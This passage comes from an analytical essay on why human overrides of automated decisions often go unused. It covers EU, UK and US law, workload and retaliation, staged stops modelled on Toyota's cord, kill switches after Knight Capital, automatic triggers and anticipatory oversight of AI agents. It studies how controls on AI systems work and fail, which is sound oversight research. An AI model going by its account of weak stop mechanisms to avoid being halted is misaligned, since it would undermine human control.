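- interpret its outputs correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
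- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure.

This covers two of the conditions for a usable override, information and a working means of intervening, but it only partly covers skill. Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough by itself, because clinicians in one of the X-ray experiments followed bad advice even after a warning that the system was unreliable. The provider can display such a warning, but the deployer decides how much time reviewers have to act on it.

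IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, recommended cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, its providers assumed that oncologists would catch its errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it confidently. A better interface might have helped them understand the system, but the hospitals would have had to give them more time.

Article 26 therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The Act doesn't define support. It could include smaller workloads, a colleague to consult or protection from a manager who dislikes overrides, and a regulator could argue that authority means little without such support. But a deployer could argue that a manual and a telephone helpline are sufficient. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources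 when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, which strengthens the deployer's argument about staffing.

Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use of the whole system, and to inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may create a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act doesn't require every deployer to keep enough staff to work without the system. A benefits office that has lost its caseworkers could therefore have a legal duty to stop using a system when it has nobody to decide applications without it. It would then have to either break the law or leave people without money.

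When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act usually requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. This protects against one careless reviewer, but if both reviewers have only a few seconds, they may miss the same error.

The meaning of effective oversight in Article 14 is still uncertain. The EDPS considers human involvement effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. If courts adopted a similar definition, a provider would probably need evidence that reviewers catch errors, such as a seeded-error test. If courts looked only at the system's design, a clear screen and a working reject button might be enough. The EDPS warns that rules based on overly simple assumptions about oversight can leave providers and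 deployers with unclear duties.

Technical standards may settle part of this. In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to draft standards for the Act's requirements, including human oversight. A provider that follows a standard accepted for this purpose is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. But CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the Commission cited the lack of standards as a reason for postponing the duties for high-risk systems. The Act also instructs the Commission to publish guidelines on applying Article 14.

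The postponement became law in July 2026. The oversight duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by their use, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until those dates, no authority can fine a company for breaching Article 14 or 26. After them, a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

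The EDPS checklist of May 2026 is the most specific European document on the burdens operators face in overriding AI systems. It includes protection from reprisals, a maximum workload per shift, and a rule that operators do nothing else while overseeing a system. Under the checklist, organisations should also look for the root causes of failures instead of a scapegoat. These items cover time and blame, which Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act don't mention. The EDPS designed the checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves, not as a formal test of compliance. The law firm DLA Piper considers it useful for companies preparing for the AI Act, but companies don't have to follow it.

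### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK has written the requirement for meaningful involvement into law. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced the UK's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether there was meaningful involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

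The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can specify cases that do or don't qualify, if Parliament approves. For example, they could decide whether a reviewer with less than a minute per file is meaningfully involved, and so whether organisations must make overrides usable.

However, the Act also reduces the number of decisions that need a reviewer. An organisation may now fully automate most significant decisions if it informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions still apply to health data and other sensitive information. The insurer would have to meet these, but a lender that uses no such data could do without its reviewers.

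Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected before the Act passed that this would remove people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. The loss is smallest where reviewers approve decisions without really checking them. If the lender removes those reviewers, customers at least learn that a machine decided, and the reviewers are no longer blamed for errors they had no time to find. If the reviewers were catching errors, customers lose more, because they have to notice each error themselves and ask for a person.

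The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If an analyst had a reject button and one second per case, the decisions would arguably not count as entirely automated, even if she never used the button. For most other organisations, human involvement must be "meaningful", which should rule out such an arrangement.

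According to the ICO, the critical question is whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect and has "the authority, discretion and competence to alter it". An employee who may formally change any decision but has to keep changes below 1% has authority without much discretion. On this reading, the regulator could object to a performance target even if no rule forbids overrides.

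In March 2026, the regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The accompanying impact assessment, ICO (2026), cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO had also found that many employers using automated tools in recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*. Some of these employers may believe their recruiters are making the decisions.

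The consultation closed on 29 May. In August, Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the regulator expected to publish final guidance during the summer, and that a code of practice on AI and automated decisions would probably not take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, which gives it more weight than ordinary guidance. Rules on workload and penalties could therefore have more force in the code than in the 2019 statement.

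Enforcement may be a greater problem than definitions. The regulator can impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, but critics accused it of ignoring thousands of complaints and threatened legal action, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). Privacy International's complaint about IPIC could clarify how much review is enough. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions and powers on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

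### Health insurance denials in the United States

Some US states regulate a much narrower kind of decision, an insurer's refusal of health care it considers medically unnecessary. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on this ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may decide that care is unnecessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

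The law also restricts the software, which may not base its determination solely on data about a group of patients or "supplant" the decisions of health professionals. A California insurer would have difficulty meeting these requirements if it denied nursing care only because similar patients had usually gone home after 17 days.

Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, which includes nurses as well as algorithms. A doctor who signed a batch of such denials without opening the files, as former Cigna employees described, would violate the law.

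Under both laws, a doctor must review the patient's case before upholding the software's denial, but an insurer may approve care without this review. The Home Office's caseworkers face the reverse burden. If doctors follow the rule, overriding a denial should take them little more time than upholding it, because they have already read the file.

But neither law sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of cases per doctor. An insurer could show a doctor each file for ten seconds and record it as an individual review. Neither law expressly forbids managers from comparing doctors' speed or the length of their patients' stays. California also sets deadlines for insurers' decisions. These protect patients from long waits, but if an insurer has too few doctors, they leave less time for each case.

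State regulators enforce these laws, and California lets its regulators inspect an insurer's AI tools. Inspectors who look only for a physician's signature would find one on every denial. They would learn more from login records showing how long each file was open, if they also checked a sample of the decisions.

Neither law would have resolved the dispute over nH Predict. The case concerns Medicare Advantage plans, where federal law takes precedence over most state rules. Federal rules already require a physician or another suitable professional to review a denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. The coordinators' alleged fear of missing their targets arose before a case reached a physician.

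California has a broader rule for other significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing and jobs. From January 2027, its privacy regulations will impose duties on businesses that use technology to replace human decision-making. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the output, review it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The definition doesn't mention the consequences for an employee who disagrees with the output.

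### Which costs the rules reach

All these rules address authority in some way, but they leave much of the override cost to the organisation.

| Rule | When a person must take part | What it does about override cost | What it leaves to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In significant decisions, unless an exception applies | A review too rushed to matter may not count | Staffing, targets, manual fallback |
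| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | In overseeing high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Requires usable controls, training and undefined "support" | Workload, career consequences, most manual fallback |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | In many decisions based on sensitive data; otherwise on request | Requires involvement to be meaningful | Workload and penalties, unless regulations or the code address them |
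| California SB 1120 | In denials based on medical necessity | Requires the reviewer to consider the patient's own case | Minimum time, performance targets |
| Arizona HB 2175 | In denials based on medical necessity | Requires individual review and independent judgement | Minimum time, performance targets |

One reason to let organisations set reviewers' workload is that some decisions take a few seconds to check and others take an hour. A fixed legal minimum review time could waste reviewers' time on simple cases and still be too short for difficult ones. The AI Act requires oversight to be commensurate with a system's risks, autonomy and context. A regulator could apply this by asking each deployer to justify its workload with evidence of how many errors its reviewers catch.

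Protection from penalties varies less between tasks. An employer may need to discipline a reviewer who overrides carelessly, but it has no comparable reason to punish one for a well-founded override. Yet none of the five rules in the table expressly prohibits such punishment. A reviewer who loses her job may have a claim under employment or whistleblower law, but she would have to bring it after the dismissal and show why her employer dismissed her.

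Fines can give an employer a reason to make overrides easier even where the law doesn't specify how. The insurer would need 224 reviewers to check every claim properly, 204 more than it has. If each costs €60,000 a year, the extra reviewers would cost about €12.2 million a year. If the insurer's annual turnover is €1 billion, the maximum GDPR fine is 4% of that, or €40 million. If a fine is its only concern, hiring the reviewers pays only if it lowers the yearly chance of the maximum fine by more than 31 percentage points. Few companies face a risk that high, and the Uber case suggests that a fine may come years after the violation.

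A regulator could also order the insurer to stop making automated decisions that break the law. This threat is more serious, because without assessors the insurer would accumulate 9,040 undecided claims a day. But the backlog would also hurt claimants, so a regulator may hesitate to issue the order. An insurer that has made itself unable to work without its model could become harder to stop from the outside as well.

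## How can an override be kept usable?

The law leaves most of the burden of overriding an AI to the organisation that uses it, so that organisation is also best placed to reduce it. Each remedy reduces a particular burden, but most also cost money, and some lead to more mistaken overrides.

### Making rejection as easy as acceptance

The Home Office asks caseworkers to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. If it asked for the same explanation in both cases, caseworkers could no longer save work by agreeing, but they would have much more to write. If the insurer's reviewers spent 20 seconds explaining each of their 10,000 daily decisions, they would use 56 of their 160 working hours. Many would probably paste in the same sentence every time.

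The insurer could instead let reviewers reject a proposal with one click, and ask them to explain 200 decisions a day, chosen at random from both acceptances and rejections. At three minutes each, the explanations would take ten hours a day in total. A reviewer would find out whether she had to explain a decision only after making it, so agreeing with the AI wouldn't spare her the work. The insurer would lose most of its written reasons for rejections, which might have helped it find faults in the model.

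Mitchell and colleagues suggest having the reviewer record her own decision before she sees the AI's. Overriding the AI then takes her no more work than agreeing with it, but this doesn't help if she trusts the AI's judgment more than her own. At ten minutes per claim, the insurer could do this for fewer than a tenth of its claims. The evidence is mixed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which this step improved people's use of algorithms, but the step brought no overall improvement in the heart-sound experiment.

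### Fewer cases and more time

Giving reviewers ten minutes for every claim would take 224 people. A cheaper option is to limit the reviewers' queue. When more claims arrive than they can check properly, managers may not cut the time per claim. The extra claims either wait or go through with an open admission that nobody checked them.

The insurer gains most from this if it sends reviewers the cases where they have information the model lacks. Suppose 1,000 claims a day come with a doctor's letter that the model can't use, and 250 of the model's 500 errors are among them. If reviewers check only these claims, spending ten minutes on each check and 15 more on each override, they get through about 700 a day and correct about 175 errors. If they chose from all claims at random, they would correct about 45.

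The other 325 errors still reach claimants, and data protection law would treat the unreviewed decisions as solely automated. The insurer may also be wrong about where the errors are. It could have reviewers check 50 of the remaining claims at random each day to find out whether a new fault has appeared elsewhere. This takes about eight hours.

Green offers a way to choose where people should take part. He asks how much a decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

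- If the decision follows fixed rules and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the algorithm can decide mostly by itself, and too much human involvement may make the results worse.
- If the decision needs judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
- In the mixed cases, people should keep deciding unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

Protected time also has to allow for fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, shifts that spread demanding reviews among several people, and alternating between work with and without the AI. These measures reduce the number of cases each person can review in a day.

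### No targets for agreeing

NaviHealth's limit on days beyond the forecast gave coordinators a reason to agree with the tool regardless of what they knew about a patient. An employer can abolish such a target without hiring anyone. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing performance measures that discourage scrutiny and ensuring that nobody oversees an output they would benefit from approving.

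The employer does lose a way to control its spending, and it has more trouble noticing a coordinator who approves extra days for everyone without looking at the file. It could instead judge her on whether her decisions were right, using planted errors and independent reviews of some of her acceptances and rejections.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest monitoring whether reviewers spend less time on each case while still approving as many, but they acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data in appraisals. Reviewers may also adapt to whatever is measured, for example by leaving files open while they do something else if their employer tracks how long each file stays open. Employers could reduce both problems by looking only at team-wide figures, but they would then have trouble finding individuals who need help.

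### Protection after a wrong override

A reviewer who overrides in good faith will sometimes be wrong. Her employer can make her more willing to override by punishing her no more for wrongly overriding the system than for wrongly agreeing with it.

An employer can start by promising in writing not to retaliate against reviewers who override the AI. It could also keep override records out of appraisals and require someone outside the team to approve any discipline that involves an override. These protections make it slower to deal with a careless reviewer, who can claim that her manager is punishing her for disagreeing with the AI. They also won't prevent subtler retaliation. A manager can give a reviewer the dullest files or pass her over for promotion, and she will rarely be able to prove why.

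### More overrides, including bad ones

If these remedies work, reviewers will reject more proposals, and some of those proposals will be correct. Suppose the share of the model's errors that reviewers reject rises from 10% to 30%, but the share of correct proposals they reject also rises from zero to 2%. With 500 errors in 10,000 claims, they correct 100 more errors but overturn 190 correct proposals. If all errors do equal harm, the remedies have made decisions worse overall, though they could improve decisions if the model were less accurate.

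Green thinks bad overrides are common and cites evidence that judges often override algorithms in punitive and racially biased ways. He wants agencies to track overrides, for example to check them for racial disparities.

An employer can also ask for a second opinion on rejections. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, and Green wants researchers to test whether this helps. To avoid deterring the first reviewer, the employer could pass the file to a colleague who does the remaining work. The employer would pay for the colleague's time, but the first reviewer would have nothing more to do. A second opinion makes most sense where a wrong rejection does serious harm, or where most past rejections were mistaken.

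### Toyota's line-stop cord

Making it easier to reject a model's outputs doesn't help managers when switching off the whole model would be too disruptive. Carmakers have faced a similar problem, because stopping an assembly line leaves everyone on it idle.

At Toyota, any worker who notices a defect can pull a cord above the line. According to a 1992 company booklet, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), a numbered lamp then lights up on a large board and a supervisor hurries to the worker's station. The line keeps moving until it reaches the next "fixed position", the point at which workers have finished one complete job. If the supervisor and the worker solve the problem before then, the supervisor pulls the cord again and the line doesn't stop. Lean Blog (2026), citing a handbook on Toyota's methods, reports that they have perhaps 5 to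 30 seconds and that most problems are solved without stopping the line.

Most pulls therefore take a few seconds of a supervisor's attention, so workers can pull the cord when they only suspect a problem. When the line does stop, the workers aren't in the middle of a job, which makes restarting easier. Toyota UK's *Andon* confirms that the line eventually stops if nobody solves the problem, so a supervisor can't keep it running by ignoring the lamp.

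The insurer could likewise stop the model in steps. Suppose 900 of the model's 10,000 daily proposals are denials and one claim type accounts for 500 claims.

| Step | What happens | Claims decided by hand each day |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Denials of one claim type wait for up to a day while a supervisor investigates | None |
| Partial stop | Reviewers decide all claims of that type | 500 |
| Approvals only | Reviewers decide every claim the model would deny | 900 |
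| Full stop | Reviewers decide everything | 10,000, of which they can manage 960 |

Any reviewer could order the first step, and the second would follow automatically if the supervisor didn't resolve the problem within a day. The 20 reviewers can manage each of the first three steps, though they would have less time to check the model's other proposals, and only a full stop creates a backlog. The main danger is that the fault is wider than it first appears and the model keeps making errors elsewhere while the supervisor investigates one claim type.

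A cord also needs people to respond to it. In 2007, workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week, according to the BBC report *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007). Schifferes blamed generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers.

Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007, later updated) adds a financial explanation from Jeffrey Liker, an expert on Toyota's methods. Ford had created team leaders to respond when workers pulled the cord. Its finance department then compared the plant's output and quality with those of another plant that built similar trucks without team leaders, and threatened to abolish the role if it didn't prove worthwhile. Liker believes that the old culture prevailed, but that Ford's approach could have worked with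 more time and better conditions.

The two totals don't adjust for the number of workers or defects at each plant, so the true difference in willingness to pull the cord may be smaller. Liker's explanation is one expert's view. Still, a finance department would have an obvious reason to target team leaders, since their wages appear in the accounts every month and the defects they prevent don't.

Mark Graban, the consultant who writes Lean Blog, points out that workers also have a personal reason not to pull the cord. The lamp lets everyone see who interrupted the work, while a worker who ignores a doubtful part goes home at the usual time. Graban thinks the supervisor's reaction decides whether workers keep using the cord, especially after someone has been wrong twice in a row. If he is right, how the insurer's supervisors treat the first few false alarms will matter more than the wording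 of its policy.

### Keeping people who can do the work

For longer stops, the insurer needs people who can decide claims without the model. In the earlier example, it could justify a stop of up to 15 working days if it had 105 of them, half its original number. That is 85 more than it employs now, and at €60,000 each they would cost €5.1 million a year.

The staff wouldn't have to sit idle. If all 105 reviewed the model's proposals on normal days, they would have about five minutes per claim instead of 57.6 seconds. The same wages would pay for better checks on individual claims and for a usable way to stop the model. But those wages would cancel much of the saving for which the insurer bought the model, and a finance department that compares the insurer with a leaner competitor will notice the cost long before any benefit.

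Staff also need practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends that employers require people who work with AI to practise regularly without it, as pilots do without autopilot, instead of leaving this to each person's good intentions. If the insurer's 20 reviewers spent half a day a week deciding claims by hand, they would decide 480 real claims that way, and the time left for each remaining claim would fall from 57.6 to about 52 seconds. This is a modest reduction, but nobody knows whether half a day is enough to preserve a particular skill.

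### Exit plans under DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA; European Union, 2022) already requires financial firms, including most insurers, to prepare for losing a technology supplier. They must be able to leave a contract without disrupting their business, breaking other rules or harming the service to clients. For services that support critical or important functions, they need a documented exit plan, which they must test sufficiently and review periodically. They must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data.

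The European Union's *RTS on ICT risk management framework* (2024), a technical standard, requires firms to test whether their continuity plans can keep critical or important functions going during an interruption.

These duties reduce the cost of a stop by making the firm look for alternatives before it needs them. But a firm can mistake the right to end a contract for the ability to do so. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* reports a warning from Copla, a compliance company, that a service can be "perfectly legal to terminate and still be operationally immovable". Copla presumably benefits when firms worry about this, but its warning also applies to the insurer's off switch.

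An exit plan may also be too slow to help with a sudden fault. A six-month plan to move to another developer's model would protect the insurer if its current developer went bankrupt, but it wouldn't help the insurer decide tomorrow's claims. The new model may share the old one's faults, particularly if both were trained on similar data. The exit rules cover outside suppliers, so they don't apply to a model that the insurer built itself.

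### Running for 72 hours without AI

One proposal is more demanding. An institution would have to prove that it can operate for 72 hours without its AI systems, under stress and with the staff it has now. The proposal is untested. Its main example is an imagined exercise at a chemical plant where AI helps to control a distillation column, and it has four main elements:

- Triggers. Staff switch the AI off or limit it to giving advice when its data becomes unreliable, when its control of the plant becomes unstable, when the plant approaches a safety limit, or when operators see that its recommendations contradict what they observe.
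- Named authority. The operator at the console can declare an emergency without asking the AI team. The shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off. Cybersecurity staff investigate but can't veto an urgent safety decision.
- A measured time to safe manual control. The plant sets a target, such as being stable within 30 minutes, and tests in drills whether people meet it. It also records how many errors they make without the AI and how many of them have taken part in a drill.
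- A cautious return. Engineers find the cause of the fault, and the AI then only advises for a while. People run the plant and compare their decisions with its suggestions.

In the imagined exercise, staff expect to regain stable control within 15 to 30 minutes but take considerably longer, and a junior operator realises that he has never run the column without the AI. This illustrates what a drill could reveal, but it isn't evidence that real plants have the problem. Chemical plants have separate safety systems that shut down equipment at dangerous pressures or temperatures without AI, while few benefits offices or insurers have anything comparable.

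The insurer would fail a strict version of the test, because 27,120 claims would be waiting after three working days without the model. It might pass a weaker version that required it to decide only urgent claims, if there were fewer than 960 of those a day. The result therefore depends on the definition of "operating", and an organisation that writes its own can choose one it will meet.

Switching off the model for a whole day as a drill would delay 9,040 claims, although the model could process them the next morning. A drill with 500 randomly chosen claims would cause no backlog but would use more than half of that day's review time. This smaller drill would test whether reviewers still know how to decide claims, but not whether the insurer could handle 10,000 of them.

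The 72-hour figure is somewhat arbitrary. A hospital may be unable to tolerate even 20 minutes of confusion, while engineers may need three weeks to repair the insurer's model. A better test would be based on how long a repair is likely to take and how quickly people would be harmed.

### What happened at Knight Capital

Financial trading firms have used fast automated systems for many years, and regulators already require firms to be able to stop them. On 1 August 2012, a faulty system at the US firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the SEC, the US markets regulator. The fault came from old code that Knight no longer meant to use but had left in its order router. Staff had installed new code incorrectly a few days earlier, so certain orders activated the old code, which couldn't tell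 when an order had been filled.

Knight bought and sold more than 397 million shares. By the time it stopped, it held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had bet about $3.15 billion against 74 others, according to the SEC order that Courthouse News quotes. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss brought the firm close to bankruptcy.

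Knight had a chance to prevent the loss before the market opened, when its system sent staff 97 automated emails about an error. But Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Once trading began, technology staff looked for the cause while the system kept sending orders. Knight also had a tool that monitored its financial risk, but the firm hadn't connected it to the order system, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Exceeding a limit therefore didn't stop any orders.

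The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with market access to have risk controls that block orders above preset limits before they reach an exchange, and to review those controls every year. Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC fines Knight Capital 12 million*. Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm paid $12 million and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

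EU rules that have applied since 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. The firms must also limit the price, value and volume of orders before sending them, test algorithms before use, and assess and validate their systems every year. Their stress tests must cover twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

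Some of this applies directly to AI. An organisation can set its monitoring to stop the system automatically when it crosses a limit, and keep it stopped while people look for the cause. It can send each warning to a particular person who must act on it. It can also test the stop under heavy load, when the stop is most likely to be needed. These measures suit AI agents that spend money, send messages or change files, because software can count such actions and block them above a limit.

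Kill functions suit the insurer's model less well. A trading firm can measure its exposure in dollars at any moment, but the insurer can't see in real time how many of its denials are wrong. A broker that stops trading also leaves little work undone, since its customers can usually send their orders through another broker. The insurer's claimants can't take their claims elsewhere, so a kill function would stop the model faster but wouldn't reduce the work that piles up afterwards.

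The US and EU requirements are a precedent for making firms build and test a stop, but they don't prove that every firm's stop will work. Knight Capital lost $460 million by neglecting a rule that had existed for two years.

### Stops that don't wait for a reviewer

Toyota also designs machines that stop by themselves and call attention to a problem, according to Toyota UK's *Jidoka*. When a stop is automatic, no worker faces the personal consequences of ordering it. The insurer could automatically hold all denials of a claim type whenever the model's denial rate for that type suddenly doubled.

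Triggers cause false alarms. If the insurer monitors 50 claim types, and normal variation sets off each trigger one day in 100, it will have a false alarm about every two days. Making the triggers less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but the insurer would then miss smaller faults. Triggers also detect only what somebody thought to measure. If the model denied the usual number of people but the wrong ones, it would set off no alarm. A trigger can also break down, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September.

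Another option is to have the model's approval expire, so that its use stops unless the approval is renewed. The insurer's board could authorise the model for three months at a time, on condition that managers show how many errors it makes and how many of those reviewers catch. To gather this evidence, experienced assessors could re-decide a sample of claims each quarter. People with doubts would no longer have to demand a stop, because those who want to keep using the model would have to justify it.

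But if 9,040 undecided claims would pile up every day without the model, the board will probably renew its approval whatever the evidence. An approval that lapses is therefore useful only if the insurer can also do without the model for a while, or at least restrict it to approving claims.

Someone outside the department that uses the system can also hold the power to stop it. The head of claims may lose her bonus if decisions are late, whereas a risk officer who reports to the board has no such reason to keep the model running. However, the risk officer knows less about the model. If she depends on the claims department for information, she may approve its recommendations without questioning them, like the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's theory. She could also stop the system too readily, because other people would have to deal with the backlog. She needs her own access to the data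 and some responsibility for the delays that stopping causes.

### Showing that oversight works before relying on it

Green doubts that better-supported reviewers can solve the problem. He argues that policies on human oversight promise protection that people can't deliver, and so make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. They also shift blame from the leaders who chose the algorithm to the staff who operate it. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy detective work.

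Green proposes "institutional oversight" of algorithms that governments use for important decisions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a report justifying its use for that decision. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the algorithm was. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would have to show that the oversight works. Developers would first run quick experiments with members of the public, then test the algorithm with the professionals who would use it. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor oversight after launch.

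The public or an elected body would then review the report and decide whether to approve it. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests that they publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they have responded.

This deals with the difficulty of override early, when reversing course is easiest. If an agency finds that its reviewers miss most errors, it can still abandon the algorithm because it hasn't yet dismissed the people who do the work. Leaders also have to personally vouch that the oversight is effective.

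The process takes time and money, and the delay may harm people if the algorithm would have made better decisions than the current staff. Green replies in part that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still improve its decisions in other ways. An experiment may also leave out what later deters reviewers from overriding. Participants in a laboratory have no backlog and no manager who dislikes overrides. If the Polish job centres had tested their profiling tool on advisers with plenty of time, the advisers might have performed well and still hardly ever overridden it at work. Agencies should therefore test with the workload and targets they intend to use, and repeat the test once reviewers' skills have had time to fade.

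### Control through design

Michael Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, argues that organisations should rely less on overrides and instead design systems to prevent errors. If a police dispatch system sends too many officers to minority neighbourhoods, for example, he would correct its data and objectives rather than ask dispatchers to second-guess each recommendation.

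In an article for the Modern War Institute, Santoro applies this to soldiers in combat who have heard that a white van poses a threat. Most white vans are harmless, so the soldiers look for clues such as how a van moves and when. Santoro argues that if such clues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model. If the situation is too unusual for the model, a tired soldier with seconds to decide probably won't do better. Commanders should settle beforehand how to balance the risk of missing an attacker against the risk of killing a civilian.

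The argument is strongest when the person has no more information than the system and no time to get more. It is weaker when the person knows something that isn't in the data, as the child-welfare workers did after hearing the caller. Santoro also wants operators to watch during use for signs that the whole system is going wrong, and to step in if it is.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, make a similar proposal for AI agents. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. Approving every reply would save her no time, but if she only looked for patterns afterwards, she might notice a breach of confidence too late. She therefore sets rules and priorities in advance and specifies when the agent must hand a message over to her. Later she inspects its records and improves the rules. Baum and colleagues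 intend this to supplement stepping in while the agent works. Their account is philosophical and includes no experiments.

Such limits reduce the number of overrides people need to make. The insurer could permanently forbid its model to deny claims. Reviewers would then decide all 900 potential denials a day by hand, which would take 150 of their 160 hours and keep them in practice. No claimant would lose cover because a reviewer had only 57.6 seconds for the case. But the insurer would pay some claims it shouldn't, because reviewers would check few of the approvals.

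But designers can set limits only against failures they foresee. Knight had a tool to monitor its risk but didn't foresee needing to stop orders automatically. The insurer's restricted model could start approving thousands of fraudulent claims or leak patients' records. Managers would then have to switch it off, and somebody would have to decide the 9,100 claims a day it had been approving.
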